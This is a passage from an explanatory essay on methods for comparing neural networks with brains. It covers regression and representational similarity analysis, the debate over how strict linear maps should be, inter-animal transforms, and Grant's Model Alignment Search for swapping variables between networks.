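### Predicting brain activity from a network

Neuroscientists usually compare networks with brains by regression. They show the same pictures to a person and a network, record both, and predict the activity of each neuron or voxel as a weighted sum of the network's activations:

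ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + c.

Researchers choose the weights using some of the pictures and measure how accurate the predictions are for the rest. Another common method, representational similarity analysis, checks whether pairs of pictures that produce similar activity in the brain also do so in the network.

Neither method tests what the activity does. Suppose a network has a unit that records whether the faces match but affects nothing else. If a child's brain uses B2, regression could predict the activity for B2 perfectly from this unit, even if the network reached its answers in some other way. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) makes the related argument that two populations of neurons can match on these measures even though their neurons divide into different groups with different roles. It recommends also comparing how each neuron responds across stimuli, but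 doesn't claim that this reveals the causal circuit.

A model can also predict one brain region well but match others poorly. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) compared models that predicted one region equally well and found that they differed in how well they matched other regions. No model's pattern across regions matched a human brain's as closely as another human brain's did. The best models for a single region were often not the best at matching the overall pattern.

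### Are linear maps too loose or too strict?

The weighted sum in a regression is a linear map, so neuroscientists face the same choice of maps as researchers who use causal abstraction. Geiger and colleagues cite one paper on each side of this dispute, but both papers reach more complicated conclusions.

Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond linear regression*, argue that the right map depends on the purpose. If we want to know whether a brain area is more like an early or a late layer of a network, the map has to be limited, because a powerful one could turn the early layer's activations into the late layer's and erase the difference. If we want to simulate a brain area accurately enough to run experiments on a computer, there is no theoretical reason to require a linear map.

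Ivanova and colleagues also question the argument that linear maps show what another brain area could easily read. Real neurons probably combine signals non-linearly and use only a few inputs, while a regression can use every voxel. Linear maps can therefore be both "overly limiting" and "overly greedy". For example, a linear decoder can recover the angle of a line from uneven responses across voxels in the visual cortex, although this unevenness is separate from the activity of the neurons that process angles. Ivanova and colleagues would measure how complex a map is rather than only check whether it is linear, much as Ayonrinde and Jaburi would penalise complicated explanations of a network.

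Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, look for the right maps by comparing animals with each other. Even two mice of the same kind don't have matching neurons, so predicting one mouse's activity from another's requires a map. The researchers propose finding the strictest class of maps that makes these predictions as accurately as possible, then using that class to test whether a model matches a mouse as well as another mouse does.

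A suitable class should make the same brain area look similar in different animals while keeping different areas apart. Thobani and colleagues measure this with

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

where *a* is the average difference between an area and the same area in other animals, and *b* is its average difference from other areas. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Kind of map | Same area, *a* | Other areas, *b* | *s* |
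|---|---|---|---|
| Matches individual neurons | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| Suitable | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Very flexible | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.67 |

Strict maps, such as those that match individual units, can make even the same brain area look different in two animals, so they don't necessarily distinguish areas better than looser maps do. Thobani and colleagues found that matching individual units was worse than linear regression at predicting activity and at telling areas or layers apart in simulated networks, 31 mice and human brain scans.

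Linear maps were too strict for the simulated networks. Two networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data were just moderately similar under a linear map. The cause was the activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum. When Thobani and colleagues undid this function, applied a linear map and then reapplied the function, predictions improved substantially. An approximate version of this method also improved predictions in mice. Linear regression did best on the human scans, perhaps because each voxel averages over many neurons, but there were too few data to try a very flexible map.

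The direction of the prediction also mattered. Suppose a brain area carries two independent features. One model carries the same two, and another carries those two plus two more that are absent from the brain. We can predict the brain perfectly from either model, because regression can give the extra features zero weight. But we can predict only half of the second model's features from the brain, compared with all of the first's. In the human data, several models predicted the brain about equally well, but predicting the models from the brain separated them and favoured one in which nearby units learn to respond alike, as neurons in the visual cortex do. So linear regression had seemed too loose largely because researchers had used it in only one direction.

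Thobani and colleagues acknowledge that in the second direction, a feature may seem to be missing from a brain only because nobody recorded the neurons that carry it. Comparing animals gives researchers a principled way to choose a map, but the test still compares responses to pictures. A model could match a mouse's responses as well as another mouse does and still respond quite differently from a mouse if someone changed its activity.

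### Swapping states between systems

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, tests that possibility for pairs of networks. The method extends distributed alignment search from one network to two. Grant learns a rotation for each network, then copies the variable from one network to the other. If **x** is the state of the network that receives the variable and **y** is the state of the network that supplies it, the new state is

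**x**′ = R₁⁻¹[(1 − S)R₁**x** + S R₂**y**].

R₁ and R₂ are the rotations, which may also stretch all coordinates equally, and S selects the coordinates that carry the variable. In one task, a network sees up to 20 objects and has to produce the same number of responses. If we copy the count from a network that has seen five objects into one that has seen three, the second network should produce five responses. Grant tests the swap in both directions and reports the result for the less successful direction.

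Swaps worked well between two recurrent networks trained separately. They mostly failed between a recurrent network and a transformer, although representational similarity analysis suggested that the two had similar states. A recurrent network keeps a running count, but these transformers recompute the count from the sequence at every step, so changing it once has little effect. The correlations did not show this difference in how the networks do the task.

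Two networks can use the same algorithm even when a swap between them fails. Grant also trained recurrent networks to give the remainder after dividing a count by 4, or to round the count to the nearest multiple of 3. Each network had a single variable for number, but numbers transferred less well between networks trained on different tasks. These networks may encode the same variable in ways that a rotation can't match. Under causal abstraction, a model with a variable for number could still be true of both.

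Successful transfer can also mislead. In model stitching, researchers train a map that converts one network's activations into a form that the later layers of another can use. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) discusses networks that could be stitched together even though they relied on different visual cues, and calls the apparent similarity misleading. According to Grant, this can happen because the map can use information that the first network carries but ignores, and because it needs to produce only one suitable state for each answer. Grant's method makes this less likely by requiring swaps to work in both directions and within each network.

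Grant proposes a version for brains that needs recordings from one system but no interventions on it. Suppose we have recorded a person's brain activity after three objects and after five. If we calculate the state that would result from putting "five" into the activity for "three", it should resemble the activity we recorded for five. The method looks for rotations that produce this resemblance and also make swaps from the brain into the network work. Grant tried it on two networks, treating one as if nobody could intervene on it, then checked the result by intervening on it. The method did better than stitching. With a real brain, researchers might be able to fit the rotations from recordings, but they would still have to stimulate neurons to test whether the swap worked.
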